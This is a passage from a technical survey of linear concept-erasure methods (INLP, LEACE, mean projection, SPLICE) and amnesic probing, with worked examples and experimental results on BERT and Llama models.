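$$r(h) = h - W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]).$$

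Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average representation from $h$. The matrix $W$ then whitens the result, making its coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance. $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between the representation and the concept, and $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along $W\Sigma_{hz}$. Finally, $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $h$.

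For a yes-or-no concept, the formula has a simpler form. If $\sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z)$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$, and $\Sigma$ has an inverse, then

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mathbb{E}[h])}{w \cdot \sigma}\,\sigma, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\sigma.$$

INLP measures the concept and subtracts it along the same direction, given by the classifier's weights. LEACE measures the concept along $w$, the best direction for a linear prediction, but subtracts it along $\sigma$, the direction in which the class means differ.

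In the enthusiasm example, $\sigma$ points along $(1, 0)$ and $w$ along $(1, -1)$. The reading is exactly $F$, so LEACE turns $(F + E, E)$ into $(E, E)$. The food has gone, the enthusiasm is intact, and the mean squared change is 1. An orthogonal projection that removes $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, E)$ and a change of 2. INLP's two rounds give $(0, 0)$ and a change of 3. (Belrose and colleagues use the same example with the coordinates swapped.)

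Ravfogel and colleagues had chosen orthogonal projections because these find the closest point in a given subspace. But the condition for guardedness fixes only what the map must send to zero, not the subspace in which the results land, so LEACE can choose that subspace. Whitening splits each coordinate of $h$ into uncorrelated parts, some correlated with the concept and the others not. A linear map that guards the concept can use only the parts that aren't correlated with it, and comes closest to the original coordinate by keeping all of them unchanged. In $F + E$, that part is $E$. The orthogonal projection discards $E$ along with $F$, although the second coordinate still contains $E$ and could be used to restore it. Because this argument applies to each coordinate separately, LEACE changes the representation least even if some coordinates count for more than others.

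Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by removing gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. After LEACE removed one direction, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, which INLP did not achieve even with 100 directions. With the existing profession classifier, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women over the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

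The difference between how many dimensions INLP and LEACE remove is larger for concepts with many values. For 18 part-of-speech tags in a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 of 768 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a classifier still predicted the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

### Mean projection and R-LACE

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already proposed removing the difference of means with an orthogonal projection. They object that INLP usually relies on a support vector machine, which largely ignores the points inside each class, so one projection along its weights can leave most of the two classes well separated. Mean projection uses every point and needs one projection for a yes-or-no concept, or $k - 1$ for $k$ classes. INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to reach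 the same state on the GloVe words.

Their comparison also explains the rise in agreement with human judgements. After mean projection, gender was no longer linearly readable, but the SimLex correlation stayed at 0.373. When they then removed further directions at random, the correlation rose as it had after INLP. The improvement therefore came from removing many directions, whatever they contained, and the explanation in terms of gender looks wrong. Any effect measured after dozens of rounds of INLP could arise the same way, so it is essential to compare it with the effect of removing random directions.

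Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat erasure as a game between a linear predictor with weights $\theta$ and an orthogonal projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P}\; \sum_{n} \ell\left(z_n,\; \theta^{\top}Ph_n\right).$$

The predictor minimises the loss $\ell$ and the projection maximises it. For linear regression on centred data, the exact solution is to remove the direction of $\sigma$, the covariance between the representation and the concept. INLP would first remove the direction of the regression weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\sigma$. This difference leads to a short proof that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

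They found no such formula for classification. Projection matrices are hard to optimize with gradient methods because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Their algorithm, R-LACE, therefore allows these averages as well, and alternates between improving the predictor and improving the projection. By the equal-means theorem, the best single direction to remove for a yes-or-no concept is again the difference of means, so an exact solution would be the same as mean projection. R-LACE only approximates this solution. In the comparison on biographies, it came close to perfect erasure but took about a hundred times as long as LEACE.

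*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups INLP and R-LACE as methods that work against a predictor, and treats LEACE as a method that sets a covariance to zero. Mean projection also sets this covariance to zero.

| Method | Directions removed for a yes-or-no concept | Guarantee | $(F + E, E)$ becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
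| INLP | one per round | none for a fixed number of rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 3 |
| R-LACE, exact solution with $k = 1$ | one | equal class means, if the optimisation succeeds | $(0, E)$ | 2 |
| Mean projection | one | equal class means | $(0, E)$ | 2 |
| LEACE | one | equal class means with the smallest change | $(E, E)$ | 1 |

The size of the change matters when the rest of the network stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information before every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, fitting the erasers one layer after another because each erasure alters what the next layer receives. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which extends mean projection to concepts with many values. Both methods erase the same concept, so much of the damage under SAL must come from something other than the loss of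 that concept.

### What erasure does to a correlated concept

Even the smallest change that erases a concept can greatly alter a correlated one. Suppose again that $h = (F, S)$, that food and service agree in 80% of reviews, and that the head computes $3 + S$. For food, the difference of means points along $(1, 0.6)$. Any linear map that sends this direction to zero preserves at most one number about each review, $S - 0.6F$. LEACE returns $(0,\, S - 0.6F)$, so a review with good food and good service now gets 3.4 stars instead of 4, even though the head does not use the food. LEACE could not leave $S$ unchanged, because $S$ by itself predicts the food correctly in 80% of cases.

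Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect the other concept. Their method, SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, adds a second condition to the one in LEACE. For a concept $z$ to remove and a task label $y$ to preserve, the map has to satisfy

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy},$$

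and SPLICE is the map that meets both conditions with the smallest change. If $z$ is food and $y$ is service, the second coordinate becomes $(S - 0.6F)/0.64$. Its covariance with service is 1, as before, but single reviews can move a long way. The review with good food and bad service drops from 2 stars to 0.5, compared with 1.4 under LEACE. The mean squared change in $h$ is 2.1 for SPLICE and 1.4 for LEACE.

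Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between LEACE, SAL and SPLICE makes no difference if one retrains a linear head afterwards without penalizing its weights. In the restaurant example, each method leaves some multiple of $S - 0.6F$, which a new head can rescale. The choice matters when the head stays frozen, as it does in an explanation.

They tested the frozen case on Llama models that continue sentences about people in various professions. Each profession had one score for its stereotypical link to men (high for "plumber") and another for its factual link (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They aimed to erase the stereotypical link and keep the factual one. For each score, the table shows the factor by which a one-point increase multiplies the odds of "he" against "she".

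| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | stereotypical | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | stereotypical | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the influence of the stereotype. SPLICE kept more of the factual influence in Llama 3 8B, but in Llama 2 7B it made that influence much stronger than before. Preserving a covariance evidently does not always preserve how the model uses it. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

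The erased representation can also reveal more than the word "guarded" suggests. In the restaurant example, $S - 0.6F$ has the following values:

| Food | Service | Share of reviews | $S - 0.6F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40% | $0.4$ |
| good | bad | 10% | $-1.6$ |
| bad | good | 10% | $1.6$ |
| bad | bad | 40% | $-0.4$ |

The average value is zero for both good food and bad food, so logistic regression predicts the same probability for every review. But the rule "good food if the value is positive" is right for 80% of reviews. The theorem doesn't apply to the number of errors, because that is not a convex loss. *Null It Out* defines guardedness by accuracy, so by its definition food quality is still not guarded. Among reviews with good service, a threshold of 1 separates good food from bad without error.

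He and colleagues call information of this last kind conditional leakage and prove that it is hard to avoid. Suppose an eraser makes the averages for good and bad food equal within each level of service. The difference that remains between good and bad food over all reviews is then

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{good food}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{bad food}] = \beta\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages for good and bad service. The factor $\beta$ is the share of good service among reviews with good food minus its share among the others, here $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Unless $\beta$ is zero, the overall difference can vanish only if $m_1 = m_0$, and then service is linearly unreadable too. An eraser therefore can't guard the food both overall and within each level of service while keeping service readable.

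He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that guards a concept within each value of the task label. In the restaurant example, it removes the direction $(1, 0)$, which leaves only the service, so the service-only head gives the same ratings as before. Their goal is privacy. For example, they want to share chest X-ray data for detecting a collapsed lung without revealing which patients have a chest tube. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They report that TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost under LEACE, with about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE.

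Guarding food within each level of service also seems better for measuring food's effect on a rating, because it preserves the service information that the head uses. But it requires labels for the correlated concept, so the user has to know which concepts are correlated with food.

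## Does a change in behaviour after erasure show that the model used the concept?

Worse predictions after a concept is erased from a model's representations do not prove that the model was using the concept, because any large edit to $h$ may damage the output and the erased directions may contain more than the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built an explanation method on the inference from worse predictions to use. They erase a property with INLP, leave the model's weights unchanged, and measure how much worse the model does at its own task.

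### Two controls

Elazar and colleagues studied BERT's ability to predict words. They took the vector for each word after BERT's last layer, so the head was only the final step that turns this vector into a word. In one setting, BERT could see the word and had to reproduce it, which it did 94% of the time. In the other, a mask hid the word, and BERT guessed it from the context with 57% accuracy. The properties included dependency labels (a word's grammatical role, such as subject), parts of speech, types of named entity, and whether a word starts or ends a phrase.

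The random-direction control removes as many directions as INLP did, but chooses them at random. If performance drops as much as it did after INLP, the loss of dimensions is enough to explain the drop, and the experiment gives no evidence that the property matters.

The gold-label control tests whether INLP removed information other than the target property. The researchers attach 32 numbers to each erased vector, using a different set for each value of the property, and train them together with additional weights in the word-prediction layer. If accuracy returns, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, the erasure must have removed other information that the task needs.

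With the words visible, erasing coarse parts of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb) lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, and supplying the labels after erasure raised it to 97.3%. A probe could identify phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for a constant guess, but erasing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Across the six properties, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how important it was to BERT's predictions.

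The kinds of errors are stronger evidence that BERT used the concept than the overall drop in accuracy. In the masked setting, erasing parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT also began to replace function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate", as one would expect if it had lost part-of-speech information.

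The gold-label control is harder to interpret. The restored accuracy of 97.3% is higher than the original 94% because the labels help even when nothing is missing. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to the intact vectors and retraining improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would mean about 97 to 98%. They also note that the labels may let the model compensate for the loss of unrelated properties.

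### The 2025 replication

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three of the properties and compares INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy with the words visible, which is 94.12% before erasure.

| Property | Method | Directions | After erasure | After random removal | With gold labels |
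|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency labels | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% | 87.06% |
| dependency labels | mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% | 96.75% |
| dependency labels | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% | 96.58% |
| fine parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% | 92.23% |
| fine parts of speech | mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% | 96.81% |
| fine parts of speech | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% | 96.83% |
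| coarse parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 96.56% |
| coarse parts of speech | mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% | 96.80% |
| coarse parts of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% | 96.79% |

For dependency labels and fine parts of speech, random removal did more damage than INLP, so INLP failed the control. Mean projection and LEACE passed it for every property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that these two methods make amnesic probing more informative, and they recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation.

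INLP removed 779 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors without reducing them all to zero, because many of the directions overlap. They are classifier weight vectors, 41 from each of 19 rounds. The test vectors originally spanned 739 dimensions, and they still spanned 110 after INLP. Random vectors overlap far less. Almost any 779 of them span the whole space, so removing them leaves a vector of zeros for every word. The head then gives the same answer every time, which is probably correct 4.67% of the time, the same accuracy Elazar and colleagues got when they removed 820 random directions in the masked setting.

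The random control therefore removed everything, while INLP left 110 dimensions. In the original study, accuracy was 56.5% after 585 random directions were removed and 12.3% after 738. A control that removed as many independent dimensions as INLP, roughly 630 to 660, would probably score between these figures, above INLP's 8.74%. INLP might well have passed this fairer test, but passing would not show much, because a model with 9% accuracy is so badly damaged.

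Mean projection has the opposite problem, because removing 41 random directions from 768 barely changes a vector. The average cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors was 0.97 for this control but 0.83 for mean projection. Another row of the table gives a better comparison, since removing 240 random directions also gave a similarity of 0.83. Accuracy stayed at 90.21% in that case, compared with 79.49% after mean projection, so the size of the change alone does not explain the drop in accuracy from erasing dependency labels.

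With gold labels added, accuracy recovered to almost 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it recovered only to 87.06% for dependency labels, so INLP had removed other useful information too. However, the size of the recovery overstates the labels' effect, because adding them required changing the output layers. For dependency labels after mean projection, this change lowered accuracy to 0.24%, while the original layers still reached 79.49% with the same vectors. Much of the rise from 0.24% to 96.75% must therefore come from retraining. Retraining a second model on the erased vectors without the labels would show how much the labels contribute.

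The pattern was the same in the masked setting. Erasing dependency labels with mean projection lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 44.61%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 56.70%. The reported numbers come from a single run, and the original finding for fine parts of speech did not replicate with INLP. Removing random directions left accuracy at 56.47% in the original 2020 experiment but at 4.86% in the replication, where INLP needed 765 directions instead of 585.

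### The probe may rely on a correlated concept

Both controls measure how much damage an erasure does, but the erased direction may matter to the task without representing the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features predict the labels perfectly.

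Their proof concerns classifiers that look for the widest gap. Take restaurant reviews with $h = (F, S)$, and let $F$ now vary in strength. When the reviewer feels mildly about the food, $F$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the service always agrees with it. The service disagrees only in reviews with strong feelings about the food, where $F$ is $3$ or $-3$. The sign of $F$ is all a classifier needs, and with the direction $(1, 0)$ the closest reviews are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With $(0.71, 0.71)$, the reviews $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ are both at a distance of 1.41. This is the widest possible gap, so a support vector machine chooses a direction that is half service. (In the earlier examples $F$ was always $1$ or $-1$, so reviews with disagreeing service were also close to the boundary and kept the classifier from tilting.)

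INLP then removes this direction, which changes the second coordinate from $S$ to $(S - F)/2$. The head $3 + S$ did not respond to the food before, but now it subtracts half a star for each unit of $F$. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing. Later rounds cannot undo it, because the projection has discarded the sum $F + S$, and they may also remove the service. Someone comparing the ratings before and after would wrongly conclude that the head had used the food.

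To test this on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues built "clean" classifiers. The concept had the same value in all their training examples, so using it could not help them learn the task. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Others predicted the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the concept, or whether a tweet mentions another user, with gender as the concept. The researchers froze each classifier and ran INLP on data in which the concept was correlated with the task to varying degrees. A good eraser should leave a clean classifier's accuracy unchanged. But accuracy on contradictions fell to that of random guessing whenever the concept and the task were correlated at all, and accuracy on the tweets fell below 60%.

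Stopping INLP early can also leave a classifier more sensitive to the concept than it was before. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. When the concept and task labels agreed in 80% of examples, several rounds of INLP made a previously insensitive classifier sensitive to length. Changing the length of the input sentence then moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

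Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly report that such classifiers use the concept. They describe the method as treating any drop in accuracy as evidence, without the two controls. The random control would probably not help, because removing directions that contain information the task needs does more damage than removing random ones. The gold-label control is more likely to help, because labels for negation cannot replace all the classifier's information about contradiction. It becomes less useful as the correlation between the two increases, because the labels alone then predict the task's answers.

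### Balanced data and better interventions

One remedy is to fit the eraser on data in which the concept and its correlate are independent. If service is equally good on average in reviews with good and bad food, the difference of means has no service component, so mean projection does not affect the service-only head. This remedy requires labels for the correlate, and it doesn't prevent the damage from running too many rounds of INLP. On the synthetic task, the clean classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50% even when length and number words were unrelated.

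More targeted erasure is not enough by itself, because LEACE also removes part of a correlated concept. *LEACE* includes a version for when every input's label is known, as in amnesic probing. This version subtracts from $h$ only what a linear regression on the label predicts, so all inputs with the same label shift by the same amount. But in the restaurant example, it gives the same result as ordinary LEACE. SPLICE and TC-LEACE address the correlation, but they require the extra labels, as balanced data does.

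Another option is to change the concept's value instead of deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They scored each intervention on completeness (how fully it changed the subject's grammatical number) and selectivity (how little it changed the other noun's). To measure both, they trained separate probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. Interventions that set the subject to the opposite number were more reliable in every layer than the erasure methods INLP and R-LACE, though no method was reliable in every layer.

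Canby and colleagues argue that earlier criticism applies mainly to concept removal. That is fair, although the new methods also face a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains this trade-off in general terms: a more powerful intervention can remove more of the target but may also do more unintended damage. Canby and colleagues also argue that earlier critics tested only whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the property after erasure. This does not fit the experiments described above, in which Kumar and colleagues kept the classifiers frozen.

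Kumar and colleagues suggest working with counterfactual pairs of texts, which break the correlation in the input. They also propose the clean-classifier experiment as a routine check for any new eraser. It seems a good check for amnesic probing, since it measures how large an effect the method produces when the true effect is zero.

### Representations the head has never met

Even an eraser that removes exactly the right direction can produce a false effect. Suppose the head computes

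$$g(h) = 3 + S + \max(0,\, 1 - |F|).$$

In every real review, $F$ is $1$ or $-1$, so the last term is zero and the food has no effect on the rating. Erasure sets $F$ to 0, and every rating rises by one star. Erasing parts of speech from BERT may have a similar effect, since the head has never processed a word without a part of speech.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use the term "hidden pathway" for a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In one of their examples, a unit computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. Class A has the representations $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, class B has $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and the unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the difference of class means to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1,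 -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone switches the network's answer from B to A. The intervention appears to succeed even though the unit plays no part in how the network recognises class A.

Unfamiliar representations are not always harmful, because the unusual part of a vector doesn't affect the output if the later layers don't respond to it. Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions all move representations away from their natural distribution, but they did not test concept erasure. When INLP erased dependency labels in the replication on BERT, the average cosine similarity between old and new vectors was 0.31, compared with 0.83 for mean projection and 0.92 for LEACE.

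However, a small distance from natural representations does not guarantee that an intervention works through the model's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. These pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway were typically closer to natural representations than successful ones that did not, according to two distance measures from earlier work. Forcing later units back into their normal range was a better test. If this removes the effect, the effect probably depended on abnormal activity. The test worked much less well on pathways that kept every unit within its normal range.

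Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a subject-verb agreement task. That intervention was not allowed to use the directions that normally carry the information, so the figure is not typical. All of these experiments replaced information instead of erasing it, so the rate for erasure could be higher or lower.

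### When nothing changes

The model may still use the concept even if its behaviour does not change after erasure. The head may use nonlinear traces of the concept that INLP and LEACE leave in place. The network may also store the information more than once. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation that contains two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. If the probe uses one copy and the model uses the other, changing the probe's copy has no effect on the output, even though the model depends on grammar.

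Tucker and colleagues found signs that BERT stores the same information more than once. In a version trained to answer questions, the first half of each word's vector carried an estimated 2.7 units of information about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The second half and the whole vector each carried an estimated 2.8, so nearly all of this information is in both halves. They then trained probes with a random part of the input hidden at each step, which forces a probe to use every copy. When they used these probes to change representations, they found effects of grammar in models where earlier probes had revealed none.

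INLP is less exposed to this problem, because it continues until a new linear probe fails and so removes every linear copy in the vector. But later layers can rebuild what it removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers may have recovered the information from nonlinear traces, or from the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, where the researchers had not erased it. If the output barely changes after erasure, the model may have recovered the property and used it as usual.

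A null result is also limited to the layer tested. Erasing phrase starts after the last layer did no harm, but this result applies only to the final word-prediction step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. In the masked setting, erasing phrase starts did the most damage in layers 5 and 7, although the loss was small.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the predicted probabilities change, or while gains on some words cancel losses on others. Elazar and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between BERT's predictions before and after erasure, which is zero only if every probability is unchanged. When the words were visible, erasing phrase starts gave a divergence of 0.01, the same as erasing random directions, compared with 3.21 for coarse parts of speech. This makes the null result for the final step much more convincing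 than accuracy alone would.

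## Why can the three methods disagree about the same network?

INLP damaged the clean classifiers that Kumar and colleagues built, even though those classifiers did not use the erased concept. A network with just two numbers in its representation can reproduce this result, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP give different results from INLP on that network.

Let $h = (a, b)$, where $a$ is $1$ if concept A is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and $b$ does the same for concept B. Each concept is present in half the inputs, and the two agree in 80% of them. The output is

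$$f = \sigma(2b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the logit $2b$ into a probability.

| $a$ | $b$ | Share of inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $1$ | 40% | 0.881 |
| $1$ | $-1$ | 10% | 0.119 |
| $-1$ | $1$ | 10% | 0.881 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 40% | 0.119 |

If neither concept causes the other, A's causal concept effect is zero, because changing A while B stays the same never changes the output. The output is still 0.457 higher on average when A is present, because B tends to be present too, and adding B raises the output by 0.762.

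### TCAV gives 0 or 1

The gradient of the logit is $(0, 2)$ for every input. A support vector machine that looks for the widest gap reads A along $(1, 0)$, so the derivative is

$$(0, 2) \cdot (1, 0) = 0.$$

Kim and colleagues count only strictly positive derivatives, so A's TCAV score is 0. That score could also mean that A consistently lowers the logit, but the score for the opposite class rules this out. The opposite class has logit $-2b$, so a concept that always lowered the first logit would score 1 for this class, whereas A scores 0 again.

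Using the difference of means changes A's score to 1, the same as B's. The average representation is $(1, 0.6)$ with A and $(-1, -0.6)$ without it, so the difference is $(2, 1.2)$. Scaled to length 1, this is $(0.857, 0.514)$, and the derivative is $2 \times 0.514 = 1.03$ for every input.

Very little has to change for the score to jump from 0 to 1. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives A a direction proportional to

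$$(0.64 + \lambda,\; 0.6\lambda),$$

so any penalty above zero produces a score of 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the derivative is only about 0.02.

Nicolson and colleagues' formal definition of entanglement does not cover this case. It calls A's vector entangled with B if every input with B has a larger inner product with the vector than every input without B. The input $(-1, 1)$ has B, and its inner product with $(1, 0.6)$ is $-0.4$, while $(1, -1)$ lacks B and its inner product is $0.4$. The vector is therefore not entangled by this definition, although the whole derivative comes from B. Comparing averages works better here, since the inner products average $1.2$ for inputs with B and $-1.2$ for inputs without it.

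### ConceptSHAP divides the credit 0.3 to 0.7

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when B is present, so the network is always right and guessing is right half the time. The best guess from $a$ alone is that B matches A, which is right for 80% of inputs. A's completeness is therefore $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. B alone has a completeness of 1, and so do both together. Averaging over the two orders gives

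$$s_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.3, \qquad s_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.6) = 0.7.$$

A gets all its credit from the order in which it joins first, when the fitted map uses $a$ as a substitute for $b$. The value 0.3 measures how well A predicts the right answer, and the same calculation could be done without a network. Yeh and colleagues note that completeness can also measure how well concepts explain a dataset independently of a model.

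The values also do not depend on how strongly the output responds to B. If the output were $\sigma(0.02b)$, the network would still be right every time and the credit would still be 0.3 and 0.7. But switching B would change the output by only 0.01.

These figures assume the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If each concept's direction is instead its difference of means, and the threshold is 0.3, the two concepts receive equal credit. After scaling $h$ to length 1, A's direction gives 0.97 for $(1, 1)$, 0.24 for $(1, -1)$ and negative numbers for the other two inputs, so only $(1, 1)$ passes the threshold. The map can output "yes" for that input and "no" for the rest, which is right 90% of the time and gives a completeness of 0.8. B's scores also pass the threshold only for $(1, 1)$, so adding B to A doesn't raise the completeness, and each concept receives 0.4.

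### INLP and LEACE change the output

INLP's first round removes $(1, 0)$ and leaves $(0, b)$. This does not change the output for any input, so a user who stopped here would correctly report no effect. But a new probe can predict A from $b$ with 80% accuracy, so INLP continues. The second round removes $(0, 1)$, which leaves nothing of the representation, and the output for $(1, 1)$ falls from 0.881 to 0.5. Erasing B removes the same two directions in the opposite order and has the same result, so INLP cannot distinguish the concept the network uses from the one it does not.

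LEACE replaces $b$ with $b - 0.6a$. For $(1, 1)$, this is 0.4, and the output is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.690$. Mean projection uses an orthogonal projection to remove the difference-of-means direction. This replaces $b$ with $(b - 0.6a)/1.36$, and the output for the same point is 0.643.

| $a$ | $b$ | Original | INLP | LEACE | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $1$ | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.643 |
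| $1$ | $-1$ | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.087 |
| $-1$ | $1$ | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.913 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.357 |

The conclusion also depends on how one measures the change. After LEACE, every output is still on the same side of 0.5, so accuracy stays at 100% and suggests no effect. But the probabilities move by an average of 0.17 in absolute value. Some rise and others fall, so the signed changes average to zero.

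LEACE also makes the output depend on A, which the original output did not. When B is present, adding A to the input lowers the output from 0.961 to 0.690. Kumar and colleagues expected such failures from any method based on a probing classifier. LEACE uses covariances instead of a classifier, but the correlation affects it similarly.

### Why full erasure has to change $b$

The equal-means theorem in *LEACE* implies that any eraser, linear or not, must change $b$, because $b$ averages $0.6$ when A is present and $-0.6$ when it is absent.

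After linear erasure, as in the restaurant example, the frozen head can receive only (apart from a constant)

$$c\,(b - 0.6a)$$

for some number $c$. Leaving the output for $(1, 1)$ unchanged would require $c = 2.5$, while leaving it unchanged for $(-1, 1)$ would require $c = 0.625$, so no choice works for both. INLP amounts to $c = 0$, mean projection to $c = 0.74$ and LEACE to $c = 1$. SPLICE, which preserves the covariance with B, has $c = 1.56$ and gives 0.777 for $(1, 1)$. All four hide A from linear probes equally well, so the requirement to hide A doesn't determine the size of the measured effect.

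An equivalent condition, given in the appendix of *LEACE*, is that every linear function of the erased representation must have the same average with and without the concept. The head's logit is such a function, and before erasure it averages $1.2$ with A and $-1.2$ without A, entirely because of B. Erasure has to close this gap, so it removes the association between A and the output whether or not A causes the output.

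The aims of erasure and causal measurement diverge here. Belrose and colleagues argue that a model can use a concept only if its output carries information about the concept. This is doubtful for the XOR output, which depends on both concepts but carries no information about either one alone. Nor does carrying information about a concept imply using it. In this example, the output carries information about A although the model doesn't use A.

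Kumar and colleagues set a different goal for an eraser, which is to remove the features that change when the concept changes and leave correlated features alone. By this standard, $(0, b)$ is a perfect result. They point out that even after a successful removal, a probe's accuracy would still equal the rate of agreement, here 80%. Their goal seems better for measuring an effect, but an accuracy of 80% does not prove that an eraser has reached it, because a representation that still contains some of $a$ could give the same accuracy.

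Erasure methods also disagree about trained networks. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. They conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. LEACE is the more precise intervention, but the example suggests that its effect may partly come from removing correlated information.

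In their experiments on Pythia, a family of language models, even the ranking of two models can change. The table gives the loss in bits per byte after erasing part-of-speech information before every layer, as in the LLaMA experiment.

| Model | No erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE and SAL disagree about which model depends more on part of speech: it seems to be the smaller one with LEACE and the larger one with SAL. After erasure with either method, both models have a loss above 2.66, the loss from predicting words by frequency alone. Erasure damages the models so badly that neither ranking is good evidence of how much they relied on part of speech.

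### How sensitivity and erasure are connected

Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 turns $h$ into $h - (v \cdot h)v$. This is a step along $v$ of size $-(v \cdot h)$. If the head $g$ is nearly linear over that distance, the output changes by the size of the step times the directional derivative:

$$g\bigl(h - (v \cdot h)v\bigr) - g(h) \approx -(v \cdot h)\,\bigl(\nabla g(h) \cdot v\bigr).$$

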